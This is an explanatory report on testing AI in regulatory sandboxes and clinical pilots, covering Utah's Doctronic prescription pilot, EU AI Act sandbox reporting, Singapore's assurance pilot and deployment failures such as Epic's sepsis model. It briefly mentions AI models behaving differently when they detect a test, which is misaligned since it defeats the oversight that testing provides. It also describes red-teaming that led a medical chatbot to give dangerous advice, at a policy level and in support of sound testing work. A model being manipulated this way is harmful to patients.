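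### The outside tests of Doctronic

In January 2026, soon after Utah's prescription pilot began, researchers at the London security company Mindgard got Doctronic's chatbot to give dangerous medical advice. About three months into the pilot, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. These findings are compatible, and the dispute was mainly about whether Mindgard's tests applied to the pilot.

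Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, although the article first describes the target as the system behind Utah's prescription bot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic excludes the company's other online services, so the chatbot was not part of the pilot.

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said the pilot's version was "structurally different" and would have rejected similar attacks, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that his company could not prove or disprove that another version existed. This was a fair answer, because the pilot requires a verified identity and an existing prescription, so outside researchers could not easily have tested it without help from Doctronic or the state.

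Pavelle also argued that a chatbot's text does not authorise a prescription. Separate code enforces the approved drug list, checks for an existing prescription and compares doses with outside databases. If that code works as Pavelle described, even a thoroughly manipulated chatbot could not prescribe a controlled drug or increase a dose.

This argument addresses the most alarming possibilities, but those checks cover only the drug and the dose. Assessing whether the drug is still suitable depends largely on what the patient tells the chatbot, and a patient who wants to avoid a clinic visit could lie about side effects or a blood test. Axios also warned that a malicious user could influence refill recommendations or medical summaries within a session. A more relevant test of the pilot would therefore be whether a person can renew an approved drug they should no longer be taking.

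Pavelle doubted that many people would try to get improper doses of the approved drugs, saying there was probably no large black market for statins. The same is true of most drugs on the list, but the original list included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that butalbital is no longer on the list, but gives no reason.

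The state concluded that the pilot's safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users", and added that the system had hard stops to prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. The conclusion is plausible and fits the finding that doctors accepted most of the AI's recommendations. But people who attack a system are not typical users, so except for controlled drugs, the conclusion doesn't resolve the concerns raised by Mindgard's tests.

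During phase one, an attacker would also have to get past the reviewing doctor, but that protection weakens in phase two. Under the amended contract, each group of drugs moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a published adversarial test of the renewal system itself.

### What a usable test report contains

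Much of the Doctronic dispute was about basic facts that a good test report would have recorded. The table lists five things such a report needs to include and what Axios and MedCity News reported about each.

| What to report | Why it matters | Doctronic case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system and version | Another version may behave differently | Public chatbot, January 2026; no version number |
| Access and effort | An easy attack is more urgent than one that takes specialists a month | Little effort, according to Mindgard; no hours or number of attempts |
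| Active defences | The tester may have faced fewer barriers than a real attacker would | None of the pilot's prescription checks or doctors; unclear whether Doctronic's conversation monitor was on |
| Worst outcome reached | Bad advice and a wrongly dispensed drug call for different responses | Dangerous text, but no prescription |
| Retest after fixes | A company may close a complaint without removing the fault | Mindgard said the flaws remained after Doctronic marked the issue resolved |

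Testers can easily misreport the worst outcome because an attack can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. Suppose they attack a prescription service 100 times and its chatbot makes a harmful recommendation in 40 cases. Separate code then blocks 38 of these, a doctor catches one, and one reaches the pharmacy. The attacks' success rate is 40% against the chatbot but 1% against the whole service. The 1% figure is a better guide to whether attacks reach patients, while the 40% figure shows how much the service depends on its other defences.

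To produce both figures, testers need to see what happens inside the system. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* recommends checking intermediate steps as well as final outputs, and describes this as necessary for AI agents.

Retesting also takes more than repeating the original attack, since a developer may have blocked only the testers' exact wording. According to Axios, Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and got an automated message two days later that the issue was resolved. On 27 January it told the company the flaws still existed, but Doctronic closed the complaint again two days later. The original testers should try close variations after each fix, and the report should list which ones still work.

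### When to test

The first round of adversarial testing should happen before the system reaches real users, when a successful attack harms nobody. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for applicants to provide a demonstration or a test copy that officials can attack before signing an agreement. Applicants with generative AI products must also list the cases from their own red teaming. For these products, the office prefers a test copy because reviewers can explore it at their own pace.

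The safety and testing protocols in the contract that Doctronic signed in 2025 covered case reviews, escalation and automated monitoring, but did not mention adversarial testing. Pavelle told Axios that the company's own safety programmes include it.

Testers should run another round after every major change. A change in supervision matters just as much as a new language model. When Doctronic's pilot moves to phase two, the software may be identical, but an attack that a doctor would have stopped could reach a pharmacy. If Doctronic tunes the system to approve more renewals, as its other founder has suggested, testers should check whether it has also become easier to mislead.

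Testing should continue during live use because attackers invent new methods. Live use also lets testers work unannounced, which helps because some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. In a prescription pilot, the state could create fictional patients and arrange for pharmacies not to fill their prescriptions. It could also require companies to forward every outside report of a security flaw, so that a support desk cannot close a report on its own.

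Utah's newer treatment pilots, run by Nolla Health and Expect Fitness, include some adversarial testing. The state says independent auditing firms and academic health organisations review decision records and stress-test the safeguards. Companies must report a critical failure within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to full human review.

### Who commissions the tests and who sees the results

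A company knows its system best and has to fix it, so it should do its own adversarial testing. But a company that controls the only test can choose a lenient tester or leave out the part most likely to fail. If the decision to expand a pilot will depend on the results, the regulator should choose the tester and set the scope, even if the company pays.

The regulator and the company should receive the full report. The public should get the five items in the table, so that customers can tell whether a product failed. The public version should omit instructions for repeating the attack, because publishing a working method before a fix would put users at risk.

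Utah is moving towards independent testing. In October 2026 it announced partnerships with outside evaluators alongside its new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). State-approved evaluators will also vet new proposals. However, the state requires companies' quarterly public reports to cover disagreements between the AI and its reviewers but not red-team results, so a company could meet the reporting requirements without disclosing a successful attack.

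In the UK, Advai helps the firms in the FCA's AI Live Testing develop, assess and deploy their systems, and the FCA describes it as a provider of "independent technical evidence". These roles can conflict, because a tester who helped design a safeguard may be slow to see its faults. In its announcement of the first group of firms, the FCA doesn't mention adversarial testing or explain who will see Advai's results. The evaluation due in early 2027 would be more useful if it covered both.

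Singapore has done the most to make outside testing a routine part of a scheme. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, matched 17 organisations with specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation required each tester to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed the application. The tests had to cover the complete application, not just the underlying model, and the application had to be in use or intended for use. Under those rules, a test of Doctronic's public chatbot could not have counted as a test of its prescription system.

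The participants came from ten industries. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal users, and most had a human in the loop, so the pilot was not typical of AI products open to the public. The organisations cared most about accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules for their particular use, and unsafe content. They rarely used standard benchmark questions and usually built test data for their own application. Many added red teaming or simulations to cover unusual situations.

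The foundation concluded that nobody has the right test data ready-made, and that producing it takes both human and AI effort. A ready-made test can miss, for example, the leak that one chatbot showed only in Mandarin.

Singapore followed the pilot with a permanent sandbox in July 2025. It extended testing to AI agents and to attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI reads, according to Siew's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* (2025). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by mid-2026. The latest 13 cases include a hospital chatbot that advises junior doctors on doses and a chatbot that offers children emotional support.

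Parents and patients might reasonably want to know whether an attack on those products succeeded. But AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) states that test results remain confidential to the tester and the organisation being tested. Regulators see them only if a participant asks for this, and a participant can avoid involving regulators altogether. Participants publish limited details, such as their methods and the difficulties they faced, but not the results.

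Confidentiality probably persuades more companies to take part, and the published methods can help others design tests. One company that tested a customer-service chatbot reported that safeguards cannot simply be copied from one setting to another, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections Insights and Readiness for 2026* (2025). This is useful advice, but it doesn't show how well the chatbot resisted attack.

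The scheme also gives testers a commercial reason to please participants because, as the foundation acknowledges, testers may use the sandbox to win business. In May 2026, Singapore announced an accreditation programme for AI testers. This should help companies find competent firms, but those firms would still have a reason to please their clients.

Singapore has published adversarial test results when the government organised the test. In November 2024, more than 50 people from nine countries attacked four language models to look for cultural bias in non-English languages. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, announced a public report on the findings. Publication was probably easier because the testers were studying general models, not a paying client's product.

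The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. High-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. The Act's sandbox rules tell authorities to help participants identify and test risks, but they don't specifically require adversarial testing. An authority could add it to each participant's testing plan.

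### Whether attacks exaggerate the risk

Adversarial tests may make products look more dangerous than they are, since most patients want the right medicine and have no reason to trick a chatbot. Mindgard also sells tools for finding AI vulnerabilities, so like other testing firms it benefits from dramatic findings. Doctronic's founders argued that all language models have weaknesses like those Mindgard found, and Garraghan largely agreed.

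The objection is right about rates of harm, but a small trial can also understate the importance of attacks, because it may not include any attackers. In an invented example, one user in 2,000 tries to manipulate a prescription service, and 40% of those who try get a harmful recommendation. Automatic checks stop 80% of these, and doctors stop 75% of the rest.

| Users | Expected attackers | Harmful recommendations | Left after automatic checks | Left after doctors' review |
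|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 200 | 40 | 10 |

A trial with 250 users has about an 88% chance of including no attackers. With a million users, ten harmful prescriptions would get through, or 40 if the service stopped having doctors check them first. An adversarial test can help estimate how many attacks get past each defence, but the objection is about how many people will attack, which the test can't establish.

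That share may also rise as a service grows. More users make an attack more profitable, and once someone publishes a method, people without much skill can copy it. Tests suggest that an attacker who keeps trying can get through about half of protections, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on what an attacker could gain. It is fairly persuasive for a service that renews statins, especially while a doctor approves every prescription. It is much weaker for the payment agents in the FCA's second test group, because a criminal who learns to redirect payments has a strong incentive to do it again.

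## What gets reported and how it becomes rules

Test results often stay private, as they do in Singapore. Most sandbox results pass from the company to the regulator, then into a final report and a public summary, before anyone uses them to write a rule, and information can be lost at each step. The EU's AI Act sets out most of these steps in law, so it is a good example to trace from start to finish.

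### The EU's deadline and the sandboxes in operation

As amended, Article 57 of the Act requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027 (European Union, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). Countries can share a sandbox or join an existing one. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, and the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) appeared in the Official Journal nine days before that date.

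The most recent count, reported by The Regulatory Review in May 2026, found one operating sandbox among the 27 member states. A more detailed count by Ahern in August 2025 also found only one, in Spain. According to Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, five other countries were building theirs, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced plans. Including Spain, that makes 26 countries, so one is unaccounted for.

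The count also depends on the definition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025, three months before Ahern counted only Spain's.

The new deadline leaves sandboxes little time to help companies prepare. The first rules on high-risk AI start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. A sandbox that opened on the last permitted day would have only four months before that date, and companies in Germany's pilot sandbox spent about five months in it.

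The European Commission must also adopt detailed rules for running the sandboxes. It published a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025, but by early December 2026 there was no sign of a final version. The final rules will probably differ, because the amending law now requires them to also cover governance. The common principles that EU governments agreed on in December 2026 apply to sandboxes in general, and *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the proposal behind them as non-binding.

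### From a company's records to a rule

In an invented example, a company tests an AI that sorts photographs of skin problems by urgency. The AI gets 20 of 640 photographs wrong. The company decides that 40 of the photographs, including eight of the 20 errors, were too blurred to count. One of the other 12 errors delays a cancer diagnosis, which is a serious incident. The table shows how reports could omit some of this information without anyone breaking the draft rules.

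| Stage | What it contains | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Company's log | 640 photographs, 20 errors, one serious incident | Nothing, if staff noticed every error |
| Results sent to the regulator | 600 photographs, 12 errors, one serious incident | The blurred photographs and their eight errors |
| Exit report | The serious incident and advice about image quality | The number of photographs and the other 11 errors |
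| Published findings | The advice | The serious incident |
| Annual report | One serious incident among ten participants | Which product it was and how many cases it handled |
| Guidance for developers | "Check image quality before use" | How much difference the check makes |

The guidance is sensible, but it omits the figures that support it. The AI got 20% of the blurred photographs wrong and 2% of the others.

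The first loss occurs because the regulator depends on what the company sends. Under the Commission's draft, authorities must keep records of sandbox activities and can ask participants for more information. But they don't have to obtain the raw results, and an official who has never heard of the blurred photographs is unlikely to ask about them. California's dispute with Cruise over crash video shows how serious a gap in the regulator's information can be.

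Under the draft, the authority has two months after the participant finishes to write an exit report. The report must describe the participant's activities, the legal requirements examined, how the authority and participant resolved the main regulatory questions, and any lessons for similar cases. It must also record serious incidents and state whether the participant completed the project.

Article 57 requires the report to cover "results", so an authority could include error rates. But the draft does not specifically require the report to give the system version, the number of cases, a comparator or errors less severe than a serious incident. Two companies could therefore have equally clean exit reports even if one tested 20 cases and the other 20,000.

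Under Article 57, an authority can publish the report only if both the authority and the company explicitly agree, so the public may never see it. Under the draft implementing regulation, the authority may separately publish key findings that aren't confidential. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU institutions on privacy law, found this part unclear and asked in its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026) whether an authority may publish key findings only when the company has refused to release the full report.

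The draft contains one useful protection against selective secrecy. The company has to identify confidential information in the sandbox plan, which it and the authority agree on before the work begins, and the authority can presume that it may disclose the rest. Because the company has to decide what is confidential before it has any results, it would find it hard to hide only the embarrassing ones. The protection is incomplete, though, since the two sides can agree to change the plan later.

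Each authority must also send the EU's AI Office an annual report covering incidents, lessons and recommendations. The Act lets authorities publish either the whole report or an abstract, but the draft requires the whole report. The EDPS asked the Commission to resolve this difference. It also wanted the rules to state clearly that authorities must notify the AI Office of temporary suspensions as well as permanent ones. Otherwise, the AI Office might not learn that a company had stopped testing for a month to fix a dangerous fault.

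The last step, turning findings into rules, is the least certain. The Commission must take the annual reports into account "where appropriate" but can read an exit report only with the company's consent. It may therefore have to base proposed changes to the law on summaries. Findings could also influence harmonised standards, the official technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the Act. According to EPRS, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

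Publishing the tests may be more useful than publishing the advice. Under the draft, authorities must release benchmarks and testing tools developed in a sandbox if they have proved relevant to compliance and releasing them would not infringe intellectual property. Another developer could then run the blurred-photograph test on its own product to check for the same weakness.

### What the exit report is worth to a company

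An exit report can help a company get its product approved, but leaving a sandbox does not amount to approval under the Commission's draft. Under Article 57, market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and notified bodies, which certify them, must take exit reports "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up their assessments to a reasonable extent.

If a company has spent three months designing a way for staff to override its AI, it makes sense for a certifier to credit that work rather than start again. But an exit report about legal duties is poor evidence of an AI system's error rate, so the certifier needs to check whether anyone ran the system and on how many cases.

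Participants also cannot be fined for infringing the AI Act if they keep to the sandbox plan and terms and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance. Participants are still liable for damage to other people.

Protection from fines makes it safer for a company to admit a fault to the regulator, but publishing the same fault could help an injured customer sue. The company therefore has a reason to disclose faults to the regulator and then refuse to publish the exit report.

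Differences between countries could make exit reports harder to trust. *Article 58* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission's rules to ensure that participation in any member state's sandbox has the same legal effects across the EU. Marcelin warns that national authorities may have unequal resources and that companies may choose less demanding sandboxes. If companies do so, a report from the most lenient authority would carry the same legal weight as one from the strictest. Recognizing exit reports across the EU would be safer if they all had to include the same basic data.

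### Testing in real conditions outside a sandbox

Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, companies can test high-risk AI on real people outside a sandbox. The company must first submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved unless national law rules out silent approval. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions.

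This route involves less contact with officials. The company must report serious incidents and tell the authority the final outcome, but it doesn't receive an exit report or the sandbox's protection from fines. It registers the test in an EU database, where the public can see the entry only if the company consents. The consent and reversibility rules protect the people in the test, but they also create selection effects. For example, an AI that decides who gets an emergency ambulance would be hard to test if its decisions must be reversible.

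The European Union's rules for real-world testing outside sandboxes originally covered high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. In 2026, the EU extended them to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. For products such as cars and aircraft, member states can allow tests under national frameworks if they first notify the Commission of those frameworks. Real-world testing may therefore grow faster outside sandboxes than inside them, with less public information about the results.

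### Two pilots that worked through the rules

Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the federal data protection commissioner and Hesse's digital ministry started a pilot in May 2025 to rehearse the sandbox the Act would require. Two medical-device companies took part, but the pilot did not test any AI. According to the final report, the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use.

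The participants worked through the overlap between the AI Act, medical-device law and data protection law. A developer may have to satisfy all three with the same product, which is a problem even before there is anything to test. Each company received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

The most useful lessons are about how to run a sandbox. The Bundesnetzagentur and its partners concluded that applicants need software that officials can test, suitable data and a legal question that matters to other companies. They also found that companies expected more legal help than the authorities could give. They recommended attaching a publishable summary to each exit report because the reports themselves are confidential.

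The partners did not solve the problem of turning findings into law. In Germany, state authorities often supervise products, but the laws are made at the federal or EU level, so an official who discovers an unworkable requirement may have no direct way to get it changed. The partners also asked how an authority can use what it learns from one company's confidential data when it later advises a competitor.

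The final report states that the pilot showed AI sandboxes to be effective if authorities choose cases carefully and follow a structured process. That conclusion is too broad for a pilot with two companies and no technical tests, but the pilot does support the narrower claim that the authorities could cooperate and identify legal problems early.

Spain's pilot was larger, with 12 high-risk systems, but according to the digital ministry it too consisted mainly of advice and help with compliance. It led to compliance guides that companies outside the pilot could use, well before most other member states had opened a sandbox.

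Neither pilot published failure rates. Like the UK's AI Airlock, both made the most progress on the rules, and neither shows that the participants' products are safe.

### The FDA pilot that did not become a rule

A pilot can also fail to change the rules because the regulator lacks the legal power. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran its Software Precertification Pilot from 2017 to 2022. The agency normally reviews medical software one product at a time, which is awkward when developers update their products every few weeks. It wanted to find out whether it could first assess a developer's general approach to quality and safety, then give that developer's products a shorter review and monitor them in use.

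The FDA chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. Staff ran trial appraisals of the companies and applied the shorter review to products the agency had already assessed in the usual way. Using past products was sensible because it let staff compare the two methods without putting patients at risk.

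The FDA concluded in its final report, in September 2022, that a new approach could suit fast-changing software but would require legislation. Under existing law, it could test the approach on new products only through a route for novel devices of low or moderate risk, and nine companies supplied few suitable devices. Three US senators had already questioned the programme's legal basis in 2018.

New legislation would have left the safety question open, because a well-run company can still release a bad product. The FDA would have needed to know whether precertified companies' products failed less often than others after a shorter review. The pilot's nine companies, several of them large and experienced, were too few and too unrepresentative to show that. A regulator planning a similar pilot could avoid part of the problem by checking at the start which legal changes a good result would require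 and what evidence legislators would want before making them.

### Promoting innovation and judging it

The EU's rules give some support to critics who accuse sandboxes of "riskwashing". Article 57 lists five aims for sandboxes: legal certainty, shared good practice, innovation and competitiveness, regulatory learning, and faster market access. Finding out whether products are safe is not on the list, although authorities must help participants identify risks and check whether their safeguards work. Authorities must also use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation".

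The same officials may choose a company, advise it, write its exit report and later decide whether its product is lawful. A German draft law of September 2025 would make the Federal Network Agency responsible for both market surveillance and the AI sandbox. If an official suggests a safeguard and it later fails, acting against the company means admitting that the advice was poor.

The Commission's draft could make the conflict worse by telling authorities to consider a project's economic viability when they select participants. An authority that has picked a company partly for its business prospects has a stake in its success. The EDPS objected that the Act contains no such criterion and that authorities might find viability impossible to assess.

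Supporters often measure success by those prospects. The Future of Life Institute cites a figure that companies that completed tests in the FCA's sandbox received 6.6 times more investment than their peers, far more than the 15% increase Cornelli and colleagues found. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap suggests that much of the larger one reflects which companies were admitted and completed testing.

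Regulators have reasonable replies. The German partners argue that early contact lets officials steer a company away from a bad design while it is still cheap to change, and that innovation and regulatory learning should support each other. The EU's rules also let authorities suspend a test when they cannot adequately reduce a serious risk. A regulator that waited until a product went on sale might find the same faults only after they had harmed people.

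These are good reasons for officials to advise companies, but they don't justify having the same officials judge the results. An authority could have one team help with the design and another write the exit report. An authority too small for two teams could pay an outside expert to recheck a sample of the data. The Commission's draft says that evaluations of the sandboxes "may" be independent, which leaves the choice to the institutions whose work is under review.

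### A minimum public record

A short public record would preserve most of the information outsiders need. The table lists seven items for this record, filled in for the invented skin-photograph trial.

| Item | Example entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Version 2.1 throughout | An update may change the error rate |
| Exposure | 640 photographs from three clinics over three months | Failures mean little without the number of cases |
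| Exclusions | 40 blurred photographs, eight sorted wrongly | Without them the error rate is 2.0%; with them it is 3.1% |
| Comparator | Nurses made 18 errors on the same 640 photographs | Readers can tell whether 3.1% is good or bad |
| Failures | 20 errors, including one serious incident | Serious incidents alone are too rare to show how well the system works |
| Withdrawals | One clinic left after two weeks because of staff shortages | A site may leave because the product is failing |
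| Who checked the data | Company doctors scored every case; an outside hospital rechecked 100 at random | Readers can judge how far to trust the count |

Readers need all seven together. If the company reported 12 errors in 600 photographs, the AI's error rate of 2.0% would look better than the nurses' 2.8%, but over the full 640 photographs the AI did slightly worse than the nurses.

Companies may object that publishing even this much would help competitors or frighten customers. But the record doesn't include source code, training data or patients' details, and a company could ask for a short delay if it had to fix a security flaw first. The risk of bad publicity is harder to remove, but it would be smaller if every participant had to publish the same items, because a company that reported its errors honestly would not be compared with others that reported none.

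EU authorities could start without a change in the law by putting the seven items in each sandbox plan and asking the company to agree in advance that none of them is confidential. Some applicants might refuse. An authority that needed their cooperation could still admit them for legal advice, but it would then have a clear reason not to describe their participation as evidence of safety.

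## What changes between the trial and wide deployment

Even a complete public record covers only the cases in the trial, and wider use will bring a different mix of cases. If the record gives the failure rate for each type of case, anyone can adjust the overall rate for the new mix with simple arithmetic. The adjusted rate is reliable only if the system fails on each type as often in wide use as it did in the trial.

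### Reweighting a trial result

To predict the failure rate in deployment, take the trial's failure rate for each type of case, multiply it by that type's share of cases in deployment, and add up the results:

expected failure rate = Σ (trial failure rate for the type × the type's share in deployment)

Suppose a hospital tests an AI dosing tool on 1,000 patients, 800 of them under 65 and 200 aged 65 or over. The tool recommends the wrong dose for eight patients in each group, so its failure rate is 1% for younger patients and 4% for older ones. In wider use, half the patients will be 65 or over.

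- Trial: (0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 4%) = 1.6%
- Deployment: (0.5 × 1%) + (0.5 × 4%) = 2.5%

A health service treating 100,000 patients should therefore expect 2,500 wrong doses instead of 1,600, although the tool has not become worse for anyone.

The prediction is also less certain than the trial result. Eight failures in 200 older patients are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 8%, and older patients make up half of the patients in deployment. Even if the 1% rate for younger patients is exactly right, the overall rate in deployment could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.4%. A trial meant to support wider use should therefore include extra patients from groups that will be common later. If a trial leaves out a group entirely, it provides no failure rate for that group to use in the prediction.

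Demographers have made this kind of adjustment for about a century. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) shows when it is valid for treatment effects, and the same reasoning applies to failure rates. In the paper's first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the effect in New York, where people are older. They can reweight the Los Angeles results by age if people of the same age respond the same way in both cities.

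The method can fail when the recorded category is only a proxy for the factor that determines the response. In the second example, the researchers record people's language skills, but the response depends on age. If New Yorkers with a given level of skill are older than people in Los Angeles with the same level, reweighting by skill gives the wrong answer.

An AI trial could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a health chatbot makes more mistakes with people who write short messages, because most of those people in the trial are too ill to type much. If short messages in wider use come mainly from healthy people in a hurry, reweighting the trial results by message length will predict too many failures.

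### Why the same kind of case may fail more often

A biased choice of participants can make the assumption false from the start, because a careless company's product may fail more often on every type of case. Even if the product stays the same, several things can change after the trial.

Human review is often the first thing to change. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets about 10 wrong. During the trial, reviewers check every decision before it takes effect and catch nine of the 10 errors, so one reaches a patient. After expansion, they check a random 5% of decisions after they take effect, much as Utah's contract with Doctronic allows in its last phase. All 10 errors then reach patients, ten times as many as during the trial, even though the software and the patients are the same.

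The reviewers may not notice, either. They check 500 decisions a month, and the chance that none of them contains an error is:

(1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 61%

In most months, the reviewers would find nothing wrong even if they recognised every error they saw. If the error rate doubled, they would still find nothing in about 37% of months. At the original error rate, they would have to check about 3,000 decisions, or 30% of the total, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

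Staff would find more errors per check if they concentrated on risky decisions. If half of all errors occurred in 500 cases that staff could identify in advance, such as those of patients taking many drugs, checking all 500 would find about five errors a month, compared with one every two months from a random sample of the same size. Some random checks would still be necessary, because nobody can identify every risky case in advance.

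Staff can also become more or less skilled as they get used to a tool. In Korom and colleagues' study of AI Consult in Kenya, the share of visits in which the first alert was the most serious kind fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts. This suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. In the later randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues warned that long-term reliance on such a tool could erode clinicians' skills. Each study lasted about three months, too short to show which effect is larger in the long run.

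New sites may lack the support the trial had. During Korom and colleagues' study, Penda Health appointed experienced users at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how their responses to alerts compared with their peers'. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Agweyu and colleagues then tested a nearly identical tool in the same network without adding incentives to use it. Reviewers of clinicians' notes again rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, but treatment failures did not fall significantly.

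Notes were better with the tool in both studies, and neither study found a significant improvement in how patients felt, so it would be wrong to conclude that the benefit disappeared without coaching. Whether the tool improves patients' health remains unproven. Penda also already had regular audits and digital records, and neither study shows how the tool would work in a clinic without them.

Updates can also change failure rates, as Waymo's school-bus problem showed after its fleet had driven 100 million miles. Misuse may become more worthwhile as a service grows, and the formula can't account for attackers if the trial had none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions a day, so some failures may appear only after release.

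### A sepsis model that did worse in other hospitals

Medicine offers the best chance to compare results before and after wider use. The studies below are informative because researchers measured AI tools in ordinary hospitals and clinics, often with tens of thousands of patients, and published the numbers. None of these studies took place in a regulatory sandbox.

The best-known warning comes from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually score such models by AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

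Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. In 2021, Wong, Otles and other researchers published an independent test that found a score of only 0.63, as *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The meta-analysis later combined results from more than 900,000 cases and found a score of 0.65.

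*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several causes, including the model's use of antibiotic orders to make predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on the order can score well on old records without giving the doctor new information. Reweighting by age or illness would not have revealed this problem, because the fault was in what the original tests measured.

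Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals could adjust using their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. The table shows the alarm threshold score each health system would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
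|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, so wider use can lead to improvement if someone measures the failures and the developer acts on them. But the right settings still varied greatly between sites. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. The two health systems made up only of specialist referral hospitals had the lowest scores, possibly because their patients were more complicated.

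Most alarms were also false at every site. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so its measured accuracy depends on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another hospital study, reports that the new version had an AUROC of 0.86 when each stay was counted once, but 0.62 when every prediction was counted. By the second method, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. Staff who receive that many false alerts may start to ignore them, which would make the model less useful than its accuracy suggests.

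Deployment also makes accuracy harder to measure. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the model's prediction look correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

### Breast screening and an AI stethoscope

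Google's AI system for reading mammograms shows how a shadow test can catch a problem before it affects anyone. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues first ran the system on old mammograms from 115,973 women in Britain (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). It found 54% of cancers, including some that doctors diagnosed only years later, while the first human reader had found 44%. It would have recalled 6.5% of women for further checks, while the human reader recalled 5.5%.

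The team then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 screening sites without letting it affect care. In the first two weeks or so, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. In live use, the AI would have sent many healthy women for further checks.

The system still ranked mammograms well by risk, but its threshold was set on 2016 data and no longer suited the mammograms of 2023. The researchers raised the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The old data had shown some sign of the problem, because the AI recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those screened on an older model by the same manufacturer. A service that used only the newer scanner could have reweighted the result and expected a higher recall rate.

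Recall rates were quick to measure, but missed cancers might not appear for years, and the new cases included only 73 cancers found at screening. A screening service could therefore correct an obvious excess of recalls within weeks and still know little about whether the AI had begun to miss more cancers.

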